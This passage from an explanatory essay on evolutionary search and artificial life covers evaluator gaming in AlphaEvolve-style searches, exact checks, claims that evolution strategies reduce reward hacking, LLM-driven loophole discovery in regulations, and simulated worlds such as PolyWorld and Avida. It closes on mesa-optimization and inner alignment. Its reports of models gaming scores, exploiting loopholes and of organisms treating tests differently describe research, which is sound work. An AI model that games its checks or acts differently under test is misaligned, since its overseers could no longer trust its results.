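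Huang and colleagues do not report how often harnesses gamed the visible tasks. Subtracting one score from the other would not reveal this either, because the two sets of tasks contain different proportions of each benchmark.

In the probe study, a separate test showed a smaller improvement than the search's own scores did. Test error fell from 3.53% for the starting design to 2.53% for the final AlphaEvolve design. A probe that the researchers designed themselves had an error of 2.64%, and the difference between it and the AlphaEvolve design was not statistically significant. Kramár and colleagues recommend starting with a small search, finding out why its results look worse on measurements it did not optimise, and only then running a larger one.

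Some problems allow an exact check, which leaves much less room for error. To check a circle packing, an evaluator has to confirm that each circle lies inside the square and that none of the 325 pairs overlap. Two circles with centres (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) do not overlap if

(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² ≥ (r₁ + r₂)²

If a candidate has to give every number as a fraction, the evaluator can test for overlapping circles without rounding. The candidate then cannot gain from overlaps too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to detect.

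Proof checkers extend this to mathematical arguments. The candidate writes a proof in a formal language, and a small program accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. Comments and persuasive explanations don't affect the result. A checker can still have bugs, and it confirms only the statement as written. If that statement leaves out a condition, the candidate may prove something true but trivial. Neither Ishibashi and colleagues nor Bäuerle and colleagues measured how much gaming an exact check would prevent. An exact check would clearly have stopped the scores above 10 billion, but none is available for questions such as whether a probe will recognise next year's cyberattacks.

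### Evolving the language model itself

A language model can also be the candidate itself, instead of writing the candidates as it does in these searches. An evolution strategy can mutate the model's weights, score the altered copies on a task and move the original weights towards those of the best copies. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Xin Qiu and colleagues applied this to models with billions of weights and claimed that it was less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning, the usual method for such training.

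There is a plausible reason for this. An evolution strategy raises the average score of the models around the current one:

average of S(w + σε)

Here w is the list of weights, S is the score, ε is a list of random numbers and σ sets the size of the changes. Suppose an exploit scores 10 but works in only 1% of the altered copies, while honest behaviour scores 1 in all of them. The exploit averages 0.1, so the strategy will favour honest behaviour. Noise in a robot simulator discourages narrow exploits in the same way.

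The argument does not apply to exploits that survive small changes to the weights. If a scorer rewards short answers, a model that always gives an empty answer could still do so in nearly every altered copy. The average score across copies would then favour the exploit as strongly as the original score did. Reinforcement learning also samples varied behaviour during training, so a fragile exploit may not last there either. A fair comparison would compare the methods at the same level of real performance, since a method that has improved the score less has also had less opportunity to exploit it.

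Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built simulated versions of 32 real sets of regulations and removed the amendments that had closed known loopholes. A language model then proposed strategies and received a score for the outcome. Reinforcement learning rediscovered 61.25% of the loopholes. With the same number of attempts, an evolutionary search that used a language model to combine and mutate strategies found 53.44%.

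This fits the idea that evolution exploits rules less, but the evolutionary search may just have been weaker. Sampling the whole budget of strategies from the unchanged model found 53.75% of the loopholes, and evolution did no better. The experiment also evolved text, not the model's weights, so it cannot test the claim about evolution strategies.

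## Survival and reproduction as the only objective

All the searches described so far need a way to compare candidates, such as a score, a judge or an opponent. A search with implicit fitness makes no such comparison, and which agents spread depends on the rules the designer sets for energy, death, birth and space.

### Expected lifetime offspring

Let l_x be the probability that an agent survives to age x, and m_x the average number of offspring it has at that age if it gets there. The number of offspring it can expect over its lifetime is

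R = l₁m₁ + l₂m₂ + l₃m₃ + …

Suppose a world contains two types of agent, one cautious and one bold, and none lives past age 3.

| Age | Cautious: survival | Cautious: births | Bold: survival | Bold: births |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 2 |

The expected number of offspring is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 for the cautious type and 1.5 + 0.4 = 1.9 for the bold type. The bold type therefore spreads, although only a fifth of its members reach age 3. Living longer helps a genotype only if it leads to more births. In a growing population, early births also contribute more to a genotype's spread because the children can start reproducing sooner, which further favours the bold type here.

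Once the world is full, the average R cannot stay above 1, since an agent can be born only when another dies. Adding agents also leaves less food for each, which lowers survival. An agent's R therefore depends on what the others are doing.

The designer never writes R down but controls everything in it. Energy use and ageing determine how long agents survive, the resources a birth requires determine how often they can reproduce, and the size of the world determines how soon they crowd each other. Changing one of these rules can have as much effect on which agents spread as rewriting a fitness function would, and the effect is often harder to predict.

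### Two energy budgets

Humphrys, in *Computational Evolution*, lists typical rules for a world where survival and reproduction are the only objective: agents get energy from food, need energy to reproduce, use it up with every action and die if they use too much. He then asks why a successful creature might do nothing. Under these rules, an inactive creature never runs out of energy.

Such a creature has no offspring, so its R is zero, but it can still take over. Suppose a world has room for 1,000 agents. Active agents live for 100 steps on average, a newborn immediately replaces each agent that dies, and 2% of newborns have a mutation that stops them moving. At first, about ten agents die per step, and an average of 0.2 of their replacements are motionless. Motionless agents never die, so they fill half the world after about 3,500 steps and eventually all of it. Evolution then stops because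 there is no room for another birth.

The remedy is to make agents use energy even when they rest. If motionless agents starve after 100 steps, about 20 of them will be alive at any time, or 2% of the population.

Suppose a simulator gives every newborn 50 units of energy, its parents contribute none, and agents can kill and eat one another. If a pair of parents uses 10 units to produce, kill and eat a child, they gain 40 units from each child they eat. A pair that uses one unit per step between them can live on that for 40 steps. If they have a child every ten steps, they can eat half their children, raise the other half and never look for food.

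If the parents have to supply the 50 units themselves, they lose 10 units on every child they eat, and the pair can no longer live this way. One parent might still gain, while the other loses, by eating a child for which each supplied half the energy.

### Tierra and its parasites

In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, the organisms are short programs that copy themselves into a shared computer memory. They need processor time to run and space for their offspring. When memory fills up, the system usually removes the oldest programs first, although programs that make errors go sooner. Ray started with a single ancestor of 80 instructions and relied on random errors for variation.

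Shorter programs soon evolved, including parasites of about 45 instructions that had lost their copying code and ran a neighbouring program's instead. Copying 45 instructions takes a little over half as long as copying 80, so a parasite with a host nearby can have nearly twice as many offspring in the same processor time, but without a host it has none. Lehman and colleagues call cases like this negative frequency-dependent selection, meaning that a trait is an advantage only while it is rare.

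Hosts that resisted the parasites evolved later, and so did programs that captured the parasites' processor time. Ray had not asked for any of this, but his rules made it possible because programs could read one another's code and shorter programs took less processor time to copy. If he had blocked programs from reading their neighbours' instructions, a program without copying code would have had no offspring.

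### PolyWorld

Yaeger's *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior* describes a richer world called PolyWorld. Its agents move over a flat surface, see an image of what is in front of them and choose their actions with a neural network. They can eat, mate, fight, turn, move and change their brightness. Every action uses energy, as does the network's own activity. Dead agents turn into food. Two agents that touch while both are trying to mate produce a child with a mixture of their genes.

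Selection by survival alone could not always get started. If the population fell below a minimum, PolyWorld added new agents, some random and some bred from the fittest so far. To choose these parents, Yaeger used an ordinary fitness function that rewarded eating, mating, moving, living a full lifespan and dying with energy to spare. The score no longer mattered once the agents could sustain their population through their own births. Some runs reached this point without any added agents, and others never reached it.

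The first successful agents were "joggers", which ran straight ahead and always tried to eat and mate. Their world had plenty of food, no barriers, and edges that wrapped around, so they bumped into everything they needed. When Yaeger made the edges deadly, agents evolved to turn in modest circles.

For a while, though, nearly every run produced what Yaeger called indolent cannibals. Levy (1992), in *Artificial Life*, describes them as forming clumps in which they mated, fought and ate without needing to move. On *Polyworld Movies*, a page of annotated recordings, Yaeger explains that newborns came with a good supply of energy, none of it taken from their parents. He changed the rule so that parents had to give each child a share of their own energy, and a gene set the size of the share. After that he still sometimes saw clusters and moving swarms, but he no longer saw the static cannibal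 populations.

This is good evidence that the energy parents spent on a birth mattered, although it is Yaeger's recollection of many runs and not a controlled comparison. The cannibals also succeeded at surviving and reproducing, the only standard that applied to them. Yaeger objected because he wanted to evolve complex behaviour, which the rules of the world did not require.

The limit on population size had a similar effect. Small agents that ran around the edge of the world bred quickly enough to reach the maximum population, which prevented agents with other behaviours from reproducing. The edge runners later evolved to stop moving late in life and have three or four offspring with others running past. In the most interesting of the early runs, agents circled food while they ate it and gathered in drifting swarms, and Yaeger could no longer sum up their behaviour in a phrase.

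### Avida

Adami and Brown (1994), in *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"*, put the self-copying programs of Tierra on a two-dimensional grid, where each program interacts only with its neighbours. They found that this helped keep the population diverse and improved its ability to adapt. They also bred programs that could do simple computations, by making those computations useful for reproduction.

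Suppose an organism executes 400 instructions to copy itself. A mutation adds 20 instructions that perform a rewarded task, and the reward doubles the speed at which the organism runs its code. Each copy now takes 420 instructions, but these run in the time that 210 took before, so the organism has about 1.9 times as many offspring in the same period.

Avida does not use a score to choose parents, but its designer still decides in advance which calculations are valuable and rewards them with extra processor time. This reward does not guarantee that organisms will evolve to perform those calculations. An organism that shortened its program from 400 instructions to 200 would copy itself twice as fast without performing any of them. Ofria also discovered that organisms had evolved to treat a test environment differently from the main one.

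### Larger worlds

PolyWorld's biggest early simulations had just over 300 agents and took about a week to run 500 generations. Researchers at Harvard's Kempner Institute have since run similar simulations on a much larger scale. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), an article from the institute, shows one of their worlds with 10,000 agents on a grid of 1024 by 1024 cells. The underlying paper, *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg et al., 2025), describes worlds of the same size that started with 32,768 agents and reached populations of over 60,000.

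Agents receive no reward signal and do not learn during their lives. Each has a small neural network without memory, typically with about 22,000 parameters. A child gets a copy of its single parent's network with random changes to the weights.

The energy budget avoids both problems described above. Resting uses less energy than any other action, but it still uses some, and agents take increasing damage as they age. Agents need water, energy and a material called biomass. The total amount of biomass is fixed, and a parent must collect enough to supply its child, so eating children cannot create more of it. Whatever an agent is carrying when it dies stays in the cell where it died.

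#### Trips inland

In the main experiment, the agents lived on a beach beside an ocean. They needed water to survive, but biomass was available on land as well. Bejjani and colleagues compared two kinds of agents. The first could sense only their own state and the cell they occupied, while the second also had a compass. The researchers ran each version four times at five world sizes, for two million steps or until the population died out.

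In a typical run without a compass, the agents on land soon died of thirst and those in the water multiplied. Some of these wandered ashore, could not find their way back and died. Their biomass stayed on the beach, where no living agent could use it. As the biomass in the water declined, the population shrank, and the last agent died after about 185,000 steps. Selection favoured agents that reproduced in the water throughout the run, but the population still died out.

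Some agents with a compass evolved to walk inland, eat and return to the water. The paper calls this mining, and the test for it is whether the free biomass on land fell at least 10% below its peak.

| World size (cells) | Starting agents | Compass: runs with mining | Compass: extinctions | No compass: runs with mining | No compass: extinctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 × 1024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
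| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Four runs per setting is few, so the researchers ran another 192 at two of the world sizes. Controlling for the compass, populations in the 512-cell-wide worlds died out at about a twenty-fifth of the rate in the 128-cell-wide ones and began mining at about six times the rate. The compass increased the rate of mining more than world size did, by a factor of about 35.

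To test whether the larger worlds did better only because they were like many small worlds side by side, the researchers compared 4 large worlds, 16 medium ones and 64 small ones, each set having the same total area and number of starting agents. With a compass, mining evolved in all the large worlds and in 15 of the 16 medium ones, but was unreliable in the small ones, where many populations went extinct. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that a larger population produces more mutations and that a successful mutant takes longer to spread across a large world, which preserves variety.

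The evidence on extinction is stronger than the evidence on mining, which depends on the 10% threshold. In the largest worlds with a compass, biomass on land fell by 11% to 16% in the first mining event, compared with 35% to 49% in the 256-cell-wide worlds. With a 20% threshold, all four runs in the 256-cell-wide worlds would still have counted as mining, but none in the largest worlds would have. The drop may have been smaller in the largest worlds because the agents cleared only part of a much longer beach. If so, a fixed percentage is a poor way to compare worlds of different sizes.

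The researchers never specified how large the population should grow, but their resource settings largely determined its size. On the 256-cell-wide beach, populations that began with anywhere from 128 to 8,192 agents reached similar sizes within 50,000 steps, because the world's resources limited how many could live there. Doubling the share of cells that held biomass from a quarter to a half raised the average peak population from 3,786 to 5,353.

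#### Sight and violence

In a world covered by water, the researchers compared blind agents with agents that could see a patch of seven by seven cells. Both kinds had a compass and could attack. At the 512-cell size, sighted populations averaged about 16,300 agents and blind ones about 7,300. Sighted agents spent 26% of their actions moving and 53% eating, while blind agents spent 42% moving and 40% eating. We would expect this if sighted agents had evolved to find food by sight.

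Sighted agents attacked in 1.5% of their actions, compared with 4.5% for blind agents, but killed about 0.75 agents per attack, twice as many as blind agents did. In smaller worlds, some blind populations had even higher kill rates, apparently because the agents were clumped together, so a high kill rate alone does not show skilled hunting.

An attack normally killed every agent in the three-by-three square in front of the attacker. When the researchers halved the damage, agents evolved to attack much less, and the population grew. No rule rewarded or punished violence directly, but the damage determined whether attacking was a good way to get food.

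The paper presents such worlds as a possible route to more intelligent agents. So far, the agents forage, hunt at short range and walk in a straight line to find water. Aaron Walsman, who led the research, told John that the aim was to find out which conditions are necessary for particular behaviours. John adds that the work is not meant to provide a new way to engineer AI systems in the near term.

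### Getting useful work from survivors

Groups of robots that adapt on their own could be useful where people cannot supervise them. In 2010 Nicolas Bredeche and Jean-Marc Montanier introduced mEDEA, an algorithm in which robots evolve while they operate, with no task and no score. Each robot carries a genotype that controls its behaviour for a fixed lifetime, and it sends a mutated copy to any robot it comes close to. At the end of its life, it randomly picks one of the genotypes it has received, deletes the others and starts again with the one it picked.

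These rules determine a genotype's expected number of offspring. If it reaches ten robots and each picks from five genotypes, it has a one-in-five chance with each robot, so its expected number is two. Meeting more robots raises that number, so mEDEA selects for robots that move around a lot, whether or not they do anything useful along the way.

Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben (2014), in *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, added tasks to this scheme and called the result MONEE. At the end of its life, a robot becomes a stationary "egg" that collects genotypes from passing robots. Robots earn credits for performing tasks and send their current total along with their genotype. The egg ranks the genotypes by credit and gives those ranked higher a better chance of becoming its next controller. Credits improve a robot's chance of reproducing,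 but the robot does not spend them, so it can send the same total to every egg it meets.

Robots still have to reach the eggs, so the environment determines which genotypes are available and the credits influence the selection among them. The researchers tested this with 100 simulated robots that earned credits by driving over green and red pucks, in 64 runs of a million steps. For comparison, they used the same world but selected genotypes at random, as in mEDEA. The robots evolved to collect far more pucks under MONEE. The number of genotypes reaching eggs levelled off at about 40 per 1,000 steps under both methods, so collecting pucks did not make the robots worse at spreading their genotypes.

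Haasdijk and colleagues point out that the task and the environment did not conflict. Looking for pucks and looking for eggs both keep a robot moving.

#### When the task and the environment conflict

If the pucks are instead all in a remote corner, a robot that works there might collect 20 pucks but pass only two eggs. Another that roams widely might collect five pucks and pass 12 eggs, each with a 20% chance of choosing it. The roaming robot would average 2.4 offspring. The first would have at most two, even if both eggs were certain to choose it, so no increase in the reward for pucks would let it match the roaming robot.

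MONEE's designers tested a milder conflict, between collecting both colours of puck and moving fast. They multiplied each robot's speed by the fraction of its pucks that were its more common colour. A robot that collected only green pucks kept its full speed, while one that collected equal numbers of each colour moved at half speed. Fast robots reach more pucks and more eggs, so the environment favoured specialists. In most runs, the whole population ended up collecting almost only one colour.

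They prevented this with an exchange rate that raises the value of scarce credits. If the genotypes in an egg have collected 30 green pucks and 10 red ones between them, each red puck counts for three times as much as a green one. With this rule, populations collected roughly equal numbers of each colour despite the loss of speed. The rule produced generalists rather than a balance between two groups of specialists. When the researchers made the speed penalty severe enough to force robots to specialise, the rule failed and populations usually settled on one colour.

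The exchange rate also makes the designer's estimate of each task's value matter less. When green pucks earned 100 times as many credits as red ones, the robots still spent considerable effort on red. This helps a designer who doesn't know how much credit each task should earn, but is less helpful if green pucks really are more important.

Haasdijk and colleagues report that halving the robots' lifetime increased the selection pressure for collecting pucks by orders of magnitude. They measured this pressure by the p-value from a test of whether robots that collected more pucks were more likely to have offspring, calculated over periods of 5,000 steps. This measure exaggerates the change, because more robots finish their lives in each period when lives are shorter, and a larger sample gives a smaller p-value even if the relationship is no stronger. But sample size cannot explain the whole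 change, since the same test showed a much smaller change for distance travelled.

A larger reward for a task can even make agents perform it worse. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (2017), a review of robots that evolve while they work, cites a study titled *Increasing Reward in Biased Natural Selection Decreases Task Performance*.

### Does evolution do worse when told what to produce?

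Toffoli (2000) argues in *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms* that engineers expect too much of evolution because they judge it by what it has achieved in nature. A cheetah looks like a brilliant solution to the problem of running fast, but speed was never a goal set in advance. Its ancestors could have become better hunters through stealth, or gained an advantage from a different metabolism, and we would have admired that instead.

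Evolution may be likely to produce some impressive adaptation but unlikely to produce the one an engineer wants. Suppose 500 such adaptations are possible in some world, and each has an independent 1% chance of evolving. There is a 99% chance that at least one will appear, but only a 1% chance that the engineer's choice will. The same caution applies to artificial worlds. Bejjani and colleagues say that their 3D viewer was critical for discovering behaviours such as mining. Because mining was discovered rather than chosen beforehand, we can't infer from its evolution how often evolution would produce a chosen behaviour.

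Toffoli's second point is that writing a fitness function can require the designer to do much of the engineering first. To evolve a camera, for example, the designer would have to reward a series of intermediate steps, because rewarding only working cameras would give too sparse a signal. Choosing those steps would require knowing what a half-finished camera should look like.

Toffoli thinks the most important difference from natural evolution is that an engineer's target stays fixed. Natural evolution also achieves little when conditions are stable, and a species typically barely changes over millions of years. Slow changes in the environment require only small adjustments, and large, sudden ones cause extinction. Evolution is fastest when organisms are each other's environment. As soon as some trees grow taller and get more sunlight, the others have to grow taller too. Toffoli argues that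 such a race regulates itself, because the organisms cannot raise the standard faster than they evolve.

MONEE is a counterexample to the broadest version of Toffoli's claim. Robots that earned credit for pucks collected far more of them than robots in the same world under mEDEA, where robots ran over pucks only by accident. However, Toffoli accepts that genetic algorithms can make local improvements, and this could be one, because a robot that already drives around only needs to steer towards the pucks it can see.

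Harder problems give Toffoli more support. In Lehman and Stanley's deceptive maze, selecting for closeness to the exit did far worse than novelty search, but in their easier maze, selecting for closeness always worked. Naming the goal was harmful when the score led agents into dead ends, which is a narrower claim than Toffoli's.

In one PolyWorld experiment, Yaeger used the complexity of the agents' neural networks as the fitness function, in a world where the food kept moving and barriers slowly grew. Complexity rose to about three times the highest level reached under natural selection in an earlier set of runs, but the agents never paid much attention to the food. This result is hard to interpret because, as Yaeger notes, natural selection had not done well in that world either, so the fixed fitness function may not be why the agents ignored the food.

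The evidence on competitive races is also mixed, and they do not always regulate themselves as Toffoli expects. Evolving the tests improved Hillis's sorting networks, but the populations in Watson and Pollack's number games could disengage or cycle.

He also thought genetic algorithms were intrinsically weak at engineering, but more recent results are evidence against this. AlphaEvolve, for example, made its advance in matrix multiplication by optimizing for a fixed score. His point about knowledge holds up better, because the language model that writes AlphaEvolve's programs has learned from a great deal of human engineering and can supply intermediate steps that the score does not describe.

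## What the selected agents themselves pursue

An agent can leave many descendants without aiming to, as PolyWorld's joggers did without any concept of offspring. Selection cannot favour one goal over another when both lead to the same behaviour, as was the case with the walking robot that followed a lamp.

Aiming at fitness would also make learning difficult, because an agent usually finds out too late how many descendants it has. An animal that burns itself needs to learn from the burn immediately, though the injury may not affect its number of offspring for years. Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that learning can make behaviour more adaptive only if the animal can innately evaluate how its actions affect its fitness. Pain is an example, since many things that damage an animal also hurt, so it learns to avoid them.

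Within a lifetime, an agent learns whatever behaviour its internal reward strengthens. Across generations, selection favours genotypes whose internal rewards lead to more offspring. If a mutation made mating unpleasant, learning would make the agent better at avoiding mates, and the mutation would soon disappear. But a reward that does harm only in conditions that none of the agent's ancestors met can survive indefinitely.

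### An inherited sense of good and bad

In the best-known experiment on this process, from 1991, Ackley and Littman tested whether agents could learn with natural selection as their only feedback (*Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, 1992). Their simulated world contained plants to eat, carnivores, walls, and trees that gave shelter. Each agent had two small neural networks. The action network controlled its movements, and the evaluation network rated its current situation with a single number. The genotype set the starting weights of both networks, but learning could change only those of the action network.

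The learning signal was the change in the rating from one step to the next:

r = E(now) − E(one step ago)

Learning made the last action more likely in similar situations if the rating rose, and less likely if it fell. Suppose an agent's evaluation network rates empty ground 0.3 and a plant within reach 0.6. A step that brings the agent next to a plant produces a signal of +0.3, so it learns to approach plants. An agent whose network rates a carnivore within reach 0.8 will learn to approach carnivores. The world has no rule that plants are good, but agents that inherit the first network tend to live longer and have more offspring.

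Ackley and Littman compared agents that both learned and evolved with four other groups: agents that only learned, agents that only evolved, agents with fixed random weights, and agents that moved at random. Populations with both learning and evolution survived to the end of the simulation more often than those with either alone, and learning alone did better than evolution alone. However, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the original work gave no confidence intervals or statistical tests and left out many of the settings.

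They rebuilt the world on a grid of 100 by 100 cells and ran 4,000 trials for each group. A trial ended when every agent was dead or after 2,000 steps.

| Group | Average survival of the population (steps) | Trials with survivors after 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 12.0% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 8.7% |
| Fixed random weights | 905 | 3.3% |
| Random movement | 864 | 3.3% |
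| Evolution only | 837 | 2.3% |

Results from the rebuilt world support the original ranking, but adding evolution to learning extended average survival by only 6%. Evolution without learning did worse than moving at random. The short trials may partly explain these results, since Ackley and Littman's longest run lasted over three million steps. The type of controller mattered more than evolution. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of adjustable if-then rules, populations with learning alone survived 1,149 steps on average, longer than neural-network populations with both learning and evolution.

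In Ackley and Littman's very long run, behaviour that agents first had to learn gradually became innate, which is known as the Baldwin effect. For example, agents that learned to approach plants were replaced by agents that did so from birth. The run also showed a shielding effect, in which a good innate action network protected a bad evaluation network from selection.

Suppose all agents flee carnivores from birth, and learning is too slow to undo this within a lifetime. A mutation that makes the evaluation network rate carnivores highly then does little harm, so such mutations can accumulate, much as the predator robots lost their ability to avoid walls. The agents' behaviour stays the same while their internal reward gets worse. If they later lived longer or learned faster, they might start approaching carnivores.

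### The best reward for a particular learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the two-level process into a precise problem. It has five parts:

- a learning agent A
- a set of possible internal reward functions, each of which assigns a number to every state the agent can be in
- a range of environments, with a probability for each
- the history h that results when A spends its life in one of these environments, learning from the reward function r
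- a fitness function F, which scores the history

The optimal reward function r is the one that gives the highest expected fitness F(h), where h is the agent's history. The agent learns only from r and never receives F. The best r depends on the agent, so one that learns faster or lives longer may need a different reward.

#### Hungry and thirsty

In the first example, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid divided by barriers. Food is in one corner and water in another. These corners vary between environments but stay the same throughout an agent's lifetime. Eating relieves hunger for one step and adds one to fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step, so a drink lasts about ten steps on average.

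The agent uses Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much future reward each action will bring in each state. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave one value to every combination of hunger and thirst. This was the best:

| State | Fitness gained per step | Best internal reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
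| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry most of the time, so the first two rows matter most. Over 20 hungry steps, it loses 1.0 in internal reward if it is thirsty throughout, and 0.6 if it is thirsty for ten of them. Drinking therefore raises its internal reward, though its fitness is zero in both cases.

The extra reward helps because it arrives quickly. If the agent were rewarded only for eating, a drink would lead to a reward only after the agent had crossed the grid to the food, and Q-learning would have to trace that benefit back one step at a time. Every reward function that outperformed the best fitness-only one penalised thirst. The penalty had to be about the right size, and the best results came at 0.04, the difference between rewards of −0.01 and −0.05. Some reward functions made quenching thirst so valuable that the agents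 did not eat often enough.

With unlimited experience, Q-learning would find the best policy even if only eating were rewarded. The reward for quenching thirst therefore makes up for the learner's limited experience. Because any relief from thirst is rewarded, a drink that relieved thirst but still left the agent unable to eat would earn the same reward without adding to its fitness.

#### Opening empty boxes

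The second example has two boxes that may contain food. When the agent opens a box, the food is available for one step and then escapes. In one version, there is no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so no behaviour can raise fitness during that time.

The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave −0.01 to a hungry agent with a box half open and −0.05 to a hungry agent otherwise. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes. When food appeared, they already knew how to get it, whereas agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn. Singh and colleagues compare this behaviour to play. An observer who saw only the first half of an agent's life might conclude, with some justification, that it cared about boxes.

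In both examples, the researchers tried every reward function on a coarse grid of values instead of evolving them. Their results therefore show which reward selection would favour, but evolution might not find it, particularly in a larger space of rewards.

### Rewarding copies of genes

Evolving a reward is slow, and in a world with many agents the best reward keeps changing as the other agents change. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) proposes Evolution via Evolutionary Reward, a method that removes the outer level that evolves the reward and uses fitness itself as the reward.

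The derivation starts from genes, because selection changes how common different genes are. Each agent carries N genes. The kinship between agents i and j is the fraction that match:

k(i, j) = matching genes ÷ N

Let K be the sum of an agent's kinship with every living agent, including itself. An agent with two children that each share half its genes, and no other relatives, has K = 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. While the agent is alive, its reward at each step is the value of K at the next step. When it dies at time T, it receives a final reward for the copies it leaves behind:

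K(T) + γK(T+1) + γ²K(T+2) + …

Here γ is a number below 1 that gives later copies less weight. Rewards during life are discounted in the same way, so an agent's total future reward at time t is always K(t+1) + γK(t+2) + γ²K(t+3) + …, whether or not the agent survives. Its death affects this total only by changing K.

An agent can therefore gain by dying. Suppose γ is 0.9 and an old agent that can no longer reproduce has five steps to live. Those steps are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66, or about 4.1. If eating the old agent lets a young clone immediately produce another clone that lives for 20 steps, the new clone is worth about 8.8.

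The algorithm cannot wait forever to calculate a dead agent's final reward, so it estimates that reward from the future rewards that the agent's surviving relatives expect, weighted by kinship.

#### What the agents learned

Abrantes and colleagues tested the method in a world of 50 by 50 cells in which agents collected food, attacked one another and produced exact clones. The world started with five founders, each with a different gene. Behaviour went through four stages. The agents first learned to survive and to attack everyone they met. They then began to reproduce, and violence within families peaked. Next they learned to recognise relatives and attacked them much less, which raised the average lifespan to its highest level. Finally, old infertile agents let younger relatives eat them.

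When the researchers blocked attacks between members of one family, that family ended up smaller, so the cannibalism seems to have helped its genes spread. Unlike in the early PolyWorld runs, eating newborns would have wasted food, because parents supplied the newborns' food and an attacker got only half of what its victim carried. Eating an old relative, however, passed some of the relative's food to an agent that could still reproduce.

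The researchers also compared their method with CMA-ES, a widely used evolution strategy, and found that their agents reached larger populations and lived longer. When they put the two best families from each method in the same world, the CMA-ES families quickly died out. This is good evidence that their method searched better in this world, but CMA-ES was not designed for agents whose opponents are also learning. The experiment included no agents with evolved internal rewards, so it cannot show whether rewarding fitness directly works better than letting a reward evolve.

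In a second world, agents had 32 genes and needed a mate. They seem to have learned to gather in one region when fertile, and the founders' genes survived better as training went on. All the agents in this world used the same neural network, and their genes did not affect its weights. Reinforcement learning, not selection among genotypes, produced the behaviour in both worlds.

Abrantes and colleagues acknowledge that the method is possible only in a simulation, where a program can compare all the genomes and calculate the reward. To speed up training, they sometimes rewarded agents instead for the food their relatives collected, again weighted by kinship. They consider the two rewards almost equivalent in such simple worlds. But food is a proxy, and if agents could store it without reproducing, this reward would favour hoarding.

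### Humans and contraception

Humans are the most frequently cited case of agents whose goals differ from fitness. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and co-authors used human evolution to explain a possible problem with AI. They call a process that searches for good systems, such as natural selection or gradient descent, a base optimizer. If it finds a system that itself searches for actions that serve some objective, they call that system a mesa-optimizer.

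"Risks from Learned Optimization" separates two problems. Outer alignment means giving the base optimizer, here the evolutionary algorithm, an objective that matches the designer's goal. Inner alignment means getting the agent's own goal to match that objective. Selection can therefore produce an agent that pursues something else even when the fitness function matches the designer's goal exactly.

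A plant follows responses that selection has built into it, so it is not a mesa-optimizer. Humans can plan, but they rarely plan to increase the frequency of their genes. They want food, sex, status, the company of their children and much else. These desires led to reproduction in the conditions in which humans evolved, but people can now satisfy many of them while using contraception or deciding not to have children.

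Hubinger and co-authors also explain why selection would favour such desires. A baby can avoid pain using only a signal from its body, but if it cared only about its genes, it would need some idea of what genes are and would have to work out how a stubbed toe affects their future. As in the hungry-thirsty example, the simpler goal is easier to use and usually has the same result.

As a warning about AI, the argument depends on three premises: that humans have goals that differ from the criterion by which they were selected, that those goals can produce bad results by that criterion, and that AI training resembles human evolution closely enough for the same thing to happen. Few people deny the first premise, so the main replies concern the other two.

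#### Eight billion people

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argued that human instincts served fitness until people became capable enough to invent condoms. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, an online essay, replies that the result matters more than the motive. It estimates that humans are over 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species. It adds that some people care about their lineage, and that these people's genes would spread if everyone else stopped having children.

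Humans can be very numerous even though few aim at fitness, so the two sides partly disagree about what counts as failure. The essay compares success with extinction, which humans have clearly avoided. Its critics compare what people do with what they could do, and many people who could have more children knowingly choose not to.

Past success is also weak evidence about the future. We know of only one species with advanced technology, and if it had died out, nobody would be here to discuss it. The essay recognises this problem but argues that, if intelligent species often stopped reproducing, we might have found the ruins of earlier ones. The lack of ruins is consistent with intelligent species rarely ending this way, but it is equally consistent with such species almost never evolving.

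Selection may eventually close the gap between what agents pursue and what they were selected for. *Could evolution produce something truly aligned with its own optimization standards?*, a forum discussion, asks whether enough further evolution would produce people who care only about spreading their genes. Suppose 1% of people have a perfectly heritable desire for large families and average 2.5 children, while everyone else averages 2. The first group would become a majority after about 21 generations, or roughly 500 years, but modern contraceptives have been common for only two or three generations. Even these descendants would want children rather than copies of their genes, so some might be happy to adopt.

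#### A measure or a target

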